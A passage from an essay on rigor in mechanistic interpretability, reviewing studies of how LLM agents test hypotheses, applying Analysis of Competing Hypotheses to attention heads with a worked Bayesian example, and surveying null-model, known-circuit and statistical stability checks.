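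When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate also rose, from 33% to 41%, even though its tests became more one-sided, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests falling from 0.50 to 0.14. So that ratio measures only part of what makes a good investigator.

This measure of bias is also fair only if incompatible tests are the useful ones. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which comes from Klayman and Ha, and reply that their rules were mostly broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise the earlier study for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule. In their game, the model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and have to work out that the category is "animal". They drew the examples from a narrow subcategory so that the first guess would usually be too narrow and only a negative test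 could correct it. Across 12 models, those that ran fewer positive tests succeeded more often (rank correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2 did best, with 75% success, and only 27% of its tests were positive.

In these games the model invents its own hypothesis. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead gave ten models a wrong one and asked them to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with runs without a starting hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss.

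The logs show that the models went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches became biased, returning documents against the wrong hypothesis much less often than before. Claude Haiku 4.5's searches returned them as often as before, so its errors arose later, in which documents it opened or how it interpreted them. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for opposing evidence, some opened more of it but became less accurate.

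### Finding a hidden fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave agents a problem much closer to circuit research. Each agent faced a simulated network of 20 genes with invented names, three external signals and three measurable outputs. The network had a single fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal permanently on. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could raise, lower or block any gene and switch on any signal. It had to commit to a diagnosis before it could attempt a repair. The seven models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5, and each investigated 60 networks.

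Every model was better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. An agent can restore the outputs by adjusting a gene downstream of the fault, so a successful repair does not identify the cause. Patching has a similar limitation in interpretability, since a patch can succeed without establishing a component's role.

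When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, those with more experiments were no more accurate (26%) than those with fewer (29%), so running too few experiments does not explain the poor diagnoses.

Underdetermination doesn't explain much of the agents' failure either. Because Gogleva and colleagues had built the networks, they could simulate every possible fault under every permitted experiment. In 14 networks, only the true fault fitted the initial readings. In another 39, other faults fitted too, but the agent could have ruled them out with permitted experiments. Only seven networks had another fault that no permitted experiment could rule out. The agents correctly diagnosed about 30% of the networks in each of the first two groups.

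They then asked how often agents chose experiments that could separate the true fault from a rival. On the 43 networks where this question applied, the agents ran 6,596 experiments before committing to a diagnosis. Of these, 24.1% could separate the two, barely more than the 19.2% expected from random choice. A figure near 100% would be unrealistic, because the agents lacked the knowledge of the network needed to work out which experiments could do so.

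Yet the agents ran so many experiments that they usually came across decisive evidence anyway. In 91% of sessions on these networks, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. The evidence was rarely complicated, since in 97% of these sessions at least one such result came from changing a single gene or signal. It also came early enough to use, because agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still blamed G008, and its repair worked.

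Agents correctly diagnosed the faulty gene or signal 71% of the time when they had pushed it both up and down, but 4% of the time when they had pushed it in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim to know why. Two-way testing may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents that already suspect the right gene may test it more thoroughly.

To find out where the reasoning failed, they gave all seven models the same records of real sessions, one for each of the 43 networks, and varied how much help the models got.

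| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full record and the two possible faults | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full record only | 0.37–0.77 |
| No record (the model's own live investigation) | 0.09–0.58 |

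The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record when they were given each fault's predictions. Without the predictions, every model's accuracy dropped. Picking one of the two faults at random would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so the weakest model did little better than chance.

These models had the result but could not work out its probability under each hypothesis, which Bayes' rule requires. This failure differs from confirmation bias, because the models were reading someone else's record and had no preferred hypothesis to defend. Listing both hypotheses did not prevent it.

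The models also read too much into inconclusive results. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results for which the two faults would produce readings that differed by less than the measurement noise. The right answer was "undetermined", and the models gave it only 30% to 53% of the time. Usually they chose the fault whose predicted reading was closer to the measured one. An interpretability agent with this habit would count a result as support for a hypothesis even when its likelihood ratio was about 1.

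The findings have some limits. All but one of the 43 records came from Claude Opus 4.6, though the drop also appeared when Gogleva and colleagues used records from a different model to repeat the two full-record tests that named the faults. The networks are artificial, and predicting their behaviour may be harder or easier than predicting what a patched attention head will do. A companion paper on the simulated environment, *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), notes that later fixes affect some of its results and says updated evaluations will follow.

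In one case from that paper, a signal that is always on can look just like a gene that is stuck on. Switching on the suspected signal distinguishes the two, because nothing changes if the signal was already on. Agents ran this test 36 times in the 56 sessions where a signal was the true cause, but only one session earned any credit for its diagnosis, and that was half credit.

### Other agents and newer models

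Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found the same neglect of evidence in a much larger audit, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from eight areas, including molecular simulation, identifying ions in a solution and inferring the layout of an electrical circuit. In 68% of the reasoning records they examined, the agent obtained some evidence and carried on without using it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. A refuting result led it to revise a belief in only 26%, and it used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in 7%.

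These percentages depend on what the agents wrote down, and an agent may use a result without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, did the labelling. Some tasks only required the agent to follow a procedure, so there was often little to revise. But agents ignored evidence in 60% of the records from tasks that required testing hypotheses.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that success depended far more on the model than on the *scaffold*, the program that prompts it and runs its tools. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix the problem. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they compared only two scaffolds, both general-purpose and neither designed around rival hypotheses.

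Most of the models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones show related weaknesses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. All eight tended not to check their conclusions against their own results and revise them.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the task of finding which of 131,072 *features* best represents a concept such as the Portuguese language. Features are directions that a separately trained network has picked out in a model's activity. The agents wrote sensible contrasting texts, such as English sentences about Portuguese, to rule out false leads. The best agent's features separated the concept from such contrasts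 almost as well as an expert's did (93 points out of 100, compared with 99). But when Tan and colleagues used the features to push the model's output towards the concept, the best agent's scored 31 and the expert's 58. The researchers also report that agents often misread their own measurements.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the test of the newest models that most closely resembles the hidden-fault study. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, is underperforming, and must recommend a repair and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra gave both a good enough repair and a good enough explanation in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Opus 5.5's repairs worked in about twice as many cases as the 17% where it got both right, so it too could often fix a system without properly explaining the cause.

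These agents, however, failed at a different point. They almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried it, but the strongest ones usually tested the right controls without finding the right dose or combination. The task may partly explain the difference, because a successful repair shows up directly in the readings, whereas to make a diagnosis the agent must work out what each possible cause predicts. All the agents did badly when two independent causes each explained part of the problem. The best, GPT-6 Astra, repaired 6% of those systems. HYVE's rule of stopping at the first supported hypothesis would suit these cases poorly, because finding one real cause does not rule out a second.

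## Whether the method suits research on model components

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no attempt to use ACH in mechanistic interpretability, although people have proposed the method in other fields. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, lists ACH among several structured techniques for analysts. Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, recommends it for forensic science but says few investigators have adopted it.

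Without any trials in the field, the case for adopting ACH depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Researchers neglect rival explanations. If they do, they need the steps in which an analyst lists the hypotheses (step 1) and compares each result with all of them (step 3).
2. They can list the true mechanism. Steps 4 and 5, which revise the list and reject hypotheses, can only lead to the truth if it is on the list.
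3. They can say what each rival predicts. Without this they cannot fill in the matrix (step 3), find the results that matter most (step 6) or say what would change their minds (step 8).
4. The matrix improves their judgement. This would justify ranking the hypotheses by it (step 5) and reporting how likely each one is (step 7).
5. The gain is worth the time. This would justify working through all eight steps.

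Researchers who accept only some of these premises could still adopt the steps that depend on them.

### How the two settings differ

| | Intelligence analysis | Research on components |
|---|---|---|
| Where evidence comes from | Mostly reports that reach the analyst | Experiments that the researcher designs |
| Repeating an observation | Seldom possible | Cheap and exact |
| Practice cases with known answers | Past events, often still disputed | Networks built from known programs |
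| Range of hypotheses | Often a few actors or events | Any operation the weights allow |
| Links between pieces of evidence | Two reports may share a source | Two scores may come from the same activity |
| Number of true hypotheses | Usually one | Possibly several for one component |

The first three rows favour interpretability. When two hypotheses are tied, an analyst has to wait for another report, but a researcher can run an experiment the same afternoon. This makes Heuer's step 8 more useful to the researcher, because the analyst's list of future events to watch for becomes a list of experiments to run.

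The other three rows cause problems. Houck tells students to write down five to seven mutually exclusive hypotheses, which works for a fire that either a thief or a protester started. Hypotheses about what a component does are harder to separate. Haklay and colleagues list the published roles of heads in six circuits, and some heads appear more than once. Head 5.5 of GPT-2 small is an induction head in the Mary and John circuit. In another circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it picks out the starting year. These two roles might be the same operation under different names, or two separate operations. In a Llama-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box, head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups.

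If an attention head has several roles, a matrix with one role per column would make researchers choose between them even though all are correct. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing narrower hypotheses about what the head does at a certain position in a certain kind of sentence, and by adding a column for the hypothesis that it has more than one role.

### Do researchers neglect rivals?

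*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual research cycle as decomposition, description and validation. Researchers can complete this cycle without considering a second hypothesis.

Several researchers did. Examples include the induction-head account of in-context learning and the matrix account of the permutation networks, and Haklay and colleagues found another in the box-tracking circuit. Prakash and colleagues had labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues examined each head on 500 examples. They checked whether it attended most to the right object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the right answer more likely, which would mean that the head had been hindering the model. Several heads did not behave like value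 fetchers. A test of the whole group would not have revealed this, because most of the heads could be value fetchers while a few did something else.

These examples show that researchers sometimes neglect rival explanations, but not how often. Critics choose papers they suspect are wrong, and other researchers have tested rivals well, as Wang and colleagues did for the S-inhibition heads. Lin and Liu's audit counted stated assumptions, not rival mechanisms, so it doesn't measure how common the neglect is. Someone could estimate that by taking a random sample of papers and counting how many tested a second role for each component. Until then, the examples are enough to justify asking authors to name at least one serious rival, since doing so takes little work.

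### Can they list the true mechanism?

This premise is weaker. In the dispute over permutation networks, a list of hypotheses drawn up in 2023 would have included explanations based on matrices and cosets, but not the account that best fits the evidence today. The essay *mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives a general reason to expect such omissions, citing Thomas Kuhn's argument that, in a field without a shared framework, reasonable researchers can reach "any one of a number of incompatible conclusions" from the same data.

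Asking for more hypotheses doesn't necessarily produce different ones. Haklay and colleagues publish part of a run in which their agent studied name mover head 9.9 and listed five hypotheses: that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whichever person is not acting, tracks the first person mentioned, looks for names at certain positions, or combines the meaning of "give" with the grammar of the sentence. All five assume that the head itself determines which person to name. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads mostly determine which name head 9.9 attends to, and head 9.9 then copies that name. In its final description, the agent still credited head 9.9 with identifying the recipient.

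The list of hypotheses can also focus on the wrong unit. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis too, because a computation may be spread over many neurons or heads. If a head has no separate role, every role listed for it will be wrong, even if the list is long.

Heuer recommends brainstorming in a mixed group, which may help but cannot guarantee that the list includes the correct explanation. Because it may be missing, there is more reason to make a list and return to it than to trust the ranking.

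### Can they say what each rival predicts?

Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience where this worked. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might hold a spare copy, or each might depend on the other. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The results favoured a mixture of the last two ideas, in which either side can sustain the plan and connections between them let one restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

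Nobody seems to have measured how well interpretability researchers make such predictions. In Gogleva and colleagues' study of simulated gene networks, language models diagnosed faults much less accurately when they had to predict each fault's effects themselves.

Unlike intelligence analysts, researchers can build working versions of the rival hypotheses. To find out what would happen if a head always attended to the previous token, they can overwrite its attention with that pattern and run the experiment. They could also compile two small networks from programs that embody the two hypotheses and patch both. These methods replace intuition with measurement, although a small compiled network may react differently from a large trained one.

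### A disputed head in Pythia-160M

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). The version with 160 million parameters has its own circuit for the Mary and John task. Haklay and colleagues list 14 heads from this circuit, and head 2.6 is the only previous-token head among them. Its published role is to copy information about each token to the next position, where induction heads can use it.

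Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently find that pattern, so they checked 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 50%.

The count differs from the score Tigges and colleagues used for previous-token heads, which is the average attention a head gives to the previous token. A head that always gave 40% of its attention to the previous token and 45% to some other token would score 0.4 on their measure, even though the previous token would never get the most attention. But a head that always attends mainly to the previous token should do well on both measures.

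Consider three hypotheses:

- **H1, the strict account:** the head always attends to the previous token.
- **H2, the context account:** the head attends to the previous token in some contexts and elsewhere in others.
- **H3, the noun account:** the head attends to the latest noun, which often happens to be the previous token. (Nouns are only an example of a kind of token that often comes just before.)

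In "When Mary and John went to the store", all three hypotheses predict that the head will attend from "went" to "John". The table below covers the case where it does and where patching the head changes the model's answer. Only the 42% figure is a reported result, and all the probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | H1: strict | H2: context | H3: noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token in task sentences | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
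| Patching the head changes the answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Previous token comes first in under half of passages (42%) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Probability after these results** | **5%** | **47%** | **47%** |

The hypotheses start out equally probable, so we can multiply down each column and divide by the total:

strict: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0315

context and noun: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 each

probability of the strict account = 0.0315 / (0.0315 + 0.28 + 0.28) = 5%

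The attention in task sentences would, by itself, raise the probability of the strict account only from 33% to 36%. The patching result doesn't change the probability, even though it might look impressive in a paper. Almost all of the change comes from the 42%. That result still has a probability of 0.05 under the strict account because the measurement could be at fault. For example, many heads put spare attention on the first position in a text. The attention tool that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent ignores that position, and a count that included it could make the previous token look less important than it is.

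Heuer's pluses and minuses would produce much the same result here. The strict account gets one minus, and the other two accounts tie with none.

### Choosing the next experiment

To separate the context account from the noun account, a researcher could move the noun, for example by changing the sentence to "When Mary and John quietly went to the store". The head should attend from "went" to "quietly" if position matters, but still to "John" if it attends to nouns. Patching the head on another thousand sentences or repeating the count on new passages would not help much to separate the two accounts.

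Suppose attention stays on the previous position. This result has a probability of 0.95 on the strict account, 0.8 on the context account (the extra word might change the context) and 0.1 on the noun account. The probabilities of the three accounts then become 11%, 79% and 10%. If attention had followed "John" instead, they would have been about 1%, 18% and 81%. Before the experiment, the two outcomes are almost equally likely, at 48% and 52%. The experiment is worth running because either outcome would raise one of the two leading accounts from 47% to about 80%.

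Another test takes even less work because it needs no new intervention. If the noun account is right, the previous token should come first about as often as it is a noun. The researcher can count how often the previous token is a noun in the same 150 passages. If the figure is only 20%, then 42% is too high for the noun account, which becomes doubtful. A figure close to 42% would support the account, because the count could easily have come out differently.

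The context account can't fail that test because it doesn't specify which contexts matter. A result of 10% or 90% would have fitted it as well as 42% did. Its lead after the sentence experiment is partly due to this vagueness, so the researcher should replace it with a more specific hypothesis, such as "attends to the previous token when both tokens belong to the same name". The new hypothesis would then need testing on new passages.

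### How the answer could be wrong

Suppose the researcher left out a fourth account, in which the head attends to one of the last few tokens with no preference for the nearest. This account might predict every result in the example, including the one with "quietly", about as well as the context account does. If it does, and all four accounts start equally probable, they finish at 6% for the strict account, 44% for the context account, 6% for the noun account and 44% for the new one. The context account's 79% therefore depended on leaving the fourth account off the list. To separate the two leaders, the researcher could look at the passages where the previous token did not receive the most attention. The fourth account predicts that the token that did was usually two or three places back, while the context account allows it to be anywhere.

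Two teams could also disagree about the same head and both be right, if they studied copies of the model saved at different points in training. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia-160M change function during training. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through.

Treating related results as independent would also distort the answer. Suppose the researcher adds a row for the average attention to the previous token on the same 150 passages, finds it low, and gives it the same probabilities as the 42% row. If the rows were independent, the strict account would finish at 1% instead of 11%. But both numbers come from the same attention patterns, so a mistake in one, such as mishandling the first position, would probably affect the other. The researcher should combine the two rows, or estimate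 how likely the second result is given the first.

### Does the matrix improve judgement?

In trials with intelligence analysts, ACH did not reliably make conclusions more accurate, but its users became better at judging how useful each piece of evidence was. That skill may matter more in interpretability, because researchers choose which evidence to collect. In the example, the row of three 0.7s shows that more patching would be wasted effort. This is a reason to test the matrix for planning experiments, but not yet evidence that it would work.

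The case for counting minuses is even weaker, because a researcher who has estimated the probabilities does not need to count. The count agrees with Bayes' rule for head 2.6 because one result is much more informative than the others and counts against only one hypothesis.

A matrix might also help other people check a claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two conflicting accounts of the permutation networks both passed peer review. It proposes a shared platform where researchers can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. A matrix could also show how each experiment bears on the rival claims. For head 2.6, it would show that the patching result supports all three accounts equally.

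Lan and colleagues also worry that passing a checklist may make a study seem more rigorous than it is, and a neatly completed matrix could do the same. Publishing the probabilities would at least let a critic change them. For example, a critic who thinks the result with "quietly" should have had a probability of 0.4 under the noun account, instead of 0.1, can calculate that the noun account's final probability would be 31%.

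### Is the gain worth the time?

Product on Purpose quotes a practitioner named Roberts, who says that ACH "takes teams hours or even days to complete". For a circuit of 26 heads, rating five results per head against three possible roles would require 390 ratings, in addition to checking whether the results were independent.

Language models could do some of this work, but they could also bring back the habit that Heuer designed the matrix to break, which is starting from one hypothesis at a time. Roberts's own program works this way. One query produces the hypotheses, and for each hypothesis another query produces evidence for and against it. Further queries score every pair of hypothesis and evidence separately from −5 to +5. The program adds up the scores, and a person reviews them. A better program would show the model one result and have it estimate how probable that result is under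 every hypothesis.

Some researchers doubt that finding a component's exact role is worth so much effort. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that the company's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems, where it can measure progress on test tasks. Tigges and colleagues' results also give some reason not to worry about every head. Individual heads changed roles during training, but the overall algorithm for the Mary and John task stayed much the same, and it was similar in models of different sizes. Someone who cares only about that algorithm may not need to know exactly what head 2.6 does in other kinds of text.

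Mistakes matter more when people act on the role assigned to a component, for example by building a monitor that treats some activity as a sign of deliberate rule-breaking. It would then be well worth spending a few days to avoid a mistake. For an ordinary circuit paper, it seems more sensible to name one or two serious rival explanations, write down what each predicts, and run the experiment on which their predictions differ most. Planning this could take less than an hour per component, although nobody has timed it.

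### A trial with interpretability researchers

A controlled trial could test all five premises. The organisers would assign interpretability researchers at random to one of three groups:

- **Usual methods:** they investigate components however they like.
- **Rivals and predictions:** they name at least two possible roles and write down what each predicts before every experiment.
- **Full ACH:** they follow all eight of Heuer's steps, including the matrix.

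All groups would get the same tools, number of experiments and amount of training. The usual-methods group could spend its training on patching, so that extra teaching would not explain any difference between groups. Comparing the first two groups would show whether naming rival hypotheses and predictions helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the rest of ACH adds anything.

The organisers would need components whose roles they know. They could follow the method Khan and colleagues used to make their 84 circuits, but they should compile new ones because the answers for those 84 are public. For each component, they could also build a second network that implements a plausible but wrong role, and check that ordinary ablation gives the same results on both networks. They would then run every permitted experiment on both to learn which experiments distinguish the two roles. In a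 few cases, no permitted experiment should distinguish them, so that the right answer is "cannot tell".

| Premise | What the trial would measure |
|---|---|
| Researchers neglect rivals | How many roles the usual-methods group tests |
| They can list the true mechanism | How often the true role appears on a researcher's list |
| They can say what each rival predicts | How well written predictions match the networks built for each role |
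| The matrix improves judgement | Correct roles, and the accuracy of the probabilities researchers give them |
| The gain is worth the time | Hours spent per correct role |

Judges who do not know which group a researcher was in would compare each description with the original program. They can probably do this consistently. When two people scored 68 of the component descriptions written by Khan and colleagues' agent HYVE, their agreement was 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

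The trial would have to be larger than most of those on ACH. Suppose researchers using their usual methods identify 50% of roles, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70% at the 5% significance level. They would need about 93 independent answers per group. If each person studies six components, and the answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement would double to 186 answers, or 31 people per group. Detecting an increase to 65% would take about 57 people per group. It may be hard to recruit that many specialists, but graduate students who know the tools could also take part. The organisers could first test the materials on language-model agents, although what helps an agent might not help a person.

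Khan and colleagues warn that their circuits, which have fewer than two components on average, are more orderly than those in naturally trained models. A method that helped on these circuits might still fail on an attention head that has several functions. The organisers could test this by compiling some components that do two things at once and scoring whether researchers find both.

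## Checks that depend less on the researcher's judgement

A researcher who fills in an ACH matrix has to think of the hypotheses and estimate the probabilities. Other checks replace some of that judgement with a measurement, a rule set beforehand or another person's work. Interpretability researchers have tried several of these checks on published circuits and methods, so there is more direct evidence about them than about ACH.

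### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers do a similar check on neural networks by running their whole analysis on a *null model*, a network that lacks the claimed mechanism, to see whether they still get an explanation. The simplest null model has the same design as the real network but random weights.

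This check has exposed a weakness in how researchers judge *sparse autoencoders*. These are separately trained networks that learn a long list of features and describe each vector of a model's activity as a sum of a few of them. The list can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe each one from text that activates it. They then test whether the description is good enough to identify the words that activate the feature in other examples.

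Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. To check that the score could be low, they also ran a trained model with random noise in place of every word, and the score fell almost to chance.

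A high average score is therefore about equally probable whether or not the model has learned the features, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Heap and colleagues measured how often a network without learned features gets a high score, which a researcher filling in a matrix would have had to guess.

But a random network still passes on patterns in its input, so a feature that responds to one particular word may correctly describe what the random network does. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random copies they kept responding to one token or a few.

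Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They held some of its parts at or near their random starting values during training. These versions did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. However, in one version the feature directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, and in every version some parts trained normally. The similar results therefore cast more doubt on the scores as measures of quality than on the features themselves.

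Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is stronger evidence against the autoencoders themselves. They generated activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in that activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

Comparison with a randomly weighted network is also a weak test. A head that copies names and a head that copies any token would both look different from a random head, so the comparison can't distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests null models closer to the real network, such as a partly trained copy or one with a single layer randomised. The addition networks that exposed the weak evidence for the coset account were null models of this kind, because they had learned a real task that has no useful cosets.

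### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can use null models to check whether a method finds things that are not there. To check whether it misses something real, they need a network whose mechanism they already know. The tool Tracr makes such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr produced the tiny network that computes the proportion of x's, on which Miller and colleagues compared kinds of ablation.

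*InterpBench* (2024) trained 86 transformers to implement known circuits, most of them from Tracr programs. HYVE's test networks came from this collection. *InterpBench* used the transformers to compare methods for finding circuits, and could tell some good methods from bad ones. The paper calls this a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these transformers will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

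*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides a way to check this argument. The team trained a network with a known circuit for the Mary and John task, then ran the same search methods on it and on ordinary models. One method patches each connection in turn. *Attribution patching* is faster and uses gradients to estimate the separate effects of patching each connection, all at once. The version in the last row averages several such estimates.

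| Method | Known circuit: true connections ranked above false ones (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from the full model (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance from the full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Averaged attribution patching | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

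Patching each connection did worse than random scores on the known circuit but better than any other method on GPT-2 small, so a poor result on a known network does not reliably predict a poor result on an ordinary one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have scored lower because it was run on fewer examples. The columns also measure different things, because nobody knows all the correct connections in GPT-2 small. Its column records only how closely the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, which a circuit can do even if some of its connections are wrong.

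Researchers can sometimes test a method on an ordinary model at a point where they already know the answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied whether language models work out intermediate values that they never write down. Merin first tried the planned test on Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote down an intermediate value, when it must already have had that value. The test failed to detect it. A probe at that point could read almost any function of the two input numbers, even random functions, with 99–100% accuracy, so accuracy could not single out the right one.

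Merin replaced the test, then tried the new version on fresh cases without changing it further, and it worked. Without this control, a later negative result would have looked like evidence that models do not compute the value. But passing a control on one kind of case does not guarantee that a test works on others. In small transformers, the new test gave a positive result wherever the value was present, even where the network did not use it.

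### Statistical tests of whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three things that should be true of an ideal circuit and devised a statistical test for each:

- **Equivalence:** on a randomly chosen example, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains has no statistical relationship to the performance of the full model.
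- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added to it at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had used as benchmarks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
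| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the other four from smaller networks. A circuit that fails all three tests can still be useful. The Mary and John circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, without much loss. A researcher who assigned a role to every part of these circuits would have explained some parts that do little.

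A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show that something is wrong. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit passes. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that beat the model by 5 logits on half the sentences and lost by 5 on the rest would pass, although it would match the model on none of them. None of the three tests checks the roles assigned to components, so a circuit can pass them all even if those roles are wrong.

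### Resampling the sentences and changing the task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the sentences used to find it. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, so that some sentences appeared twice or more and others not at all, and repeated the search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The result averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that average, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

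Settings mattered even more in some cases. On the task of completing a later year, one way of searching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10, and the two circuits shared only three connections. The first circuit's output differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs and the second's on 20%, so their performance gave almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

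Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled versions exceeds 0.8. They caution that low overlap does not prove underdetermination, because a noisy search would also produce it. A circuit with high overlap can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake on every sample.

A circuit may also be stable because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, the Mary and John task and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. They repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons.

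| | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent and usually important, but removing one task's circuit did about as much damage as removing another's. The circuits mostly shared MLP layers, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. A researcher who studied only addition could easily have described these shared components as a mechanism for addition.

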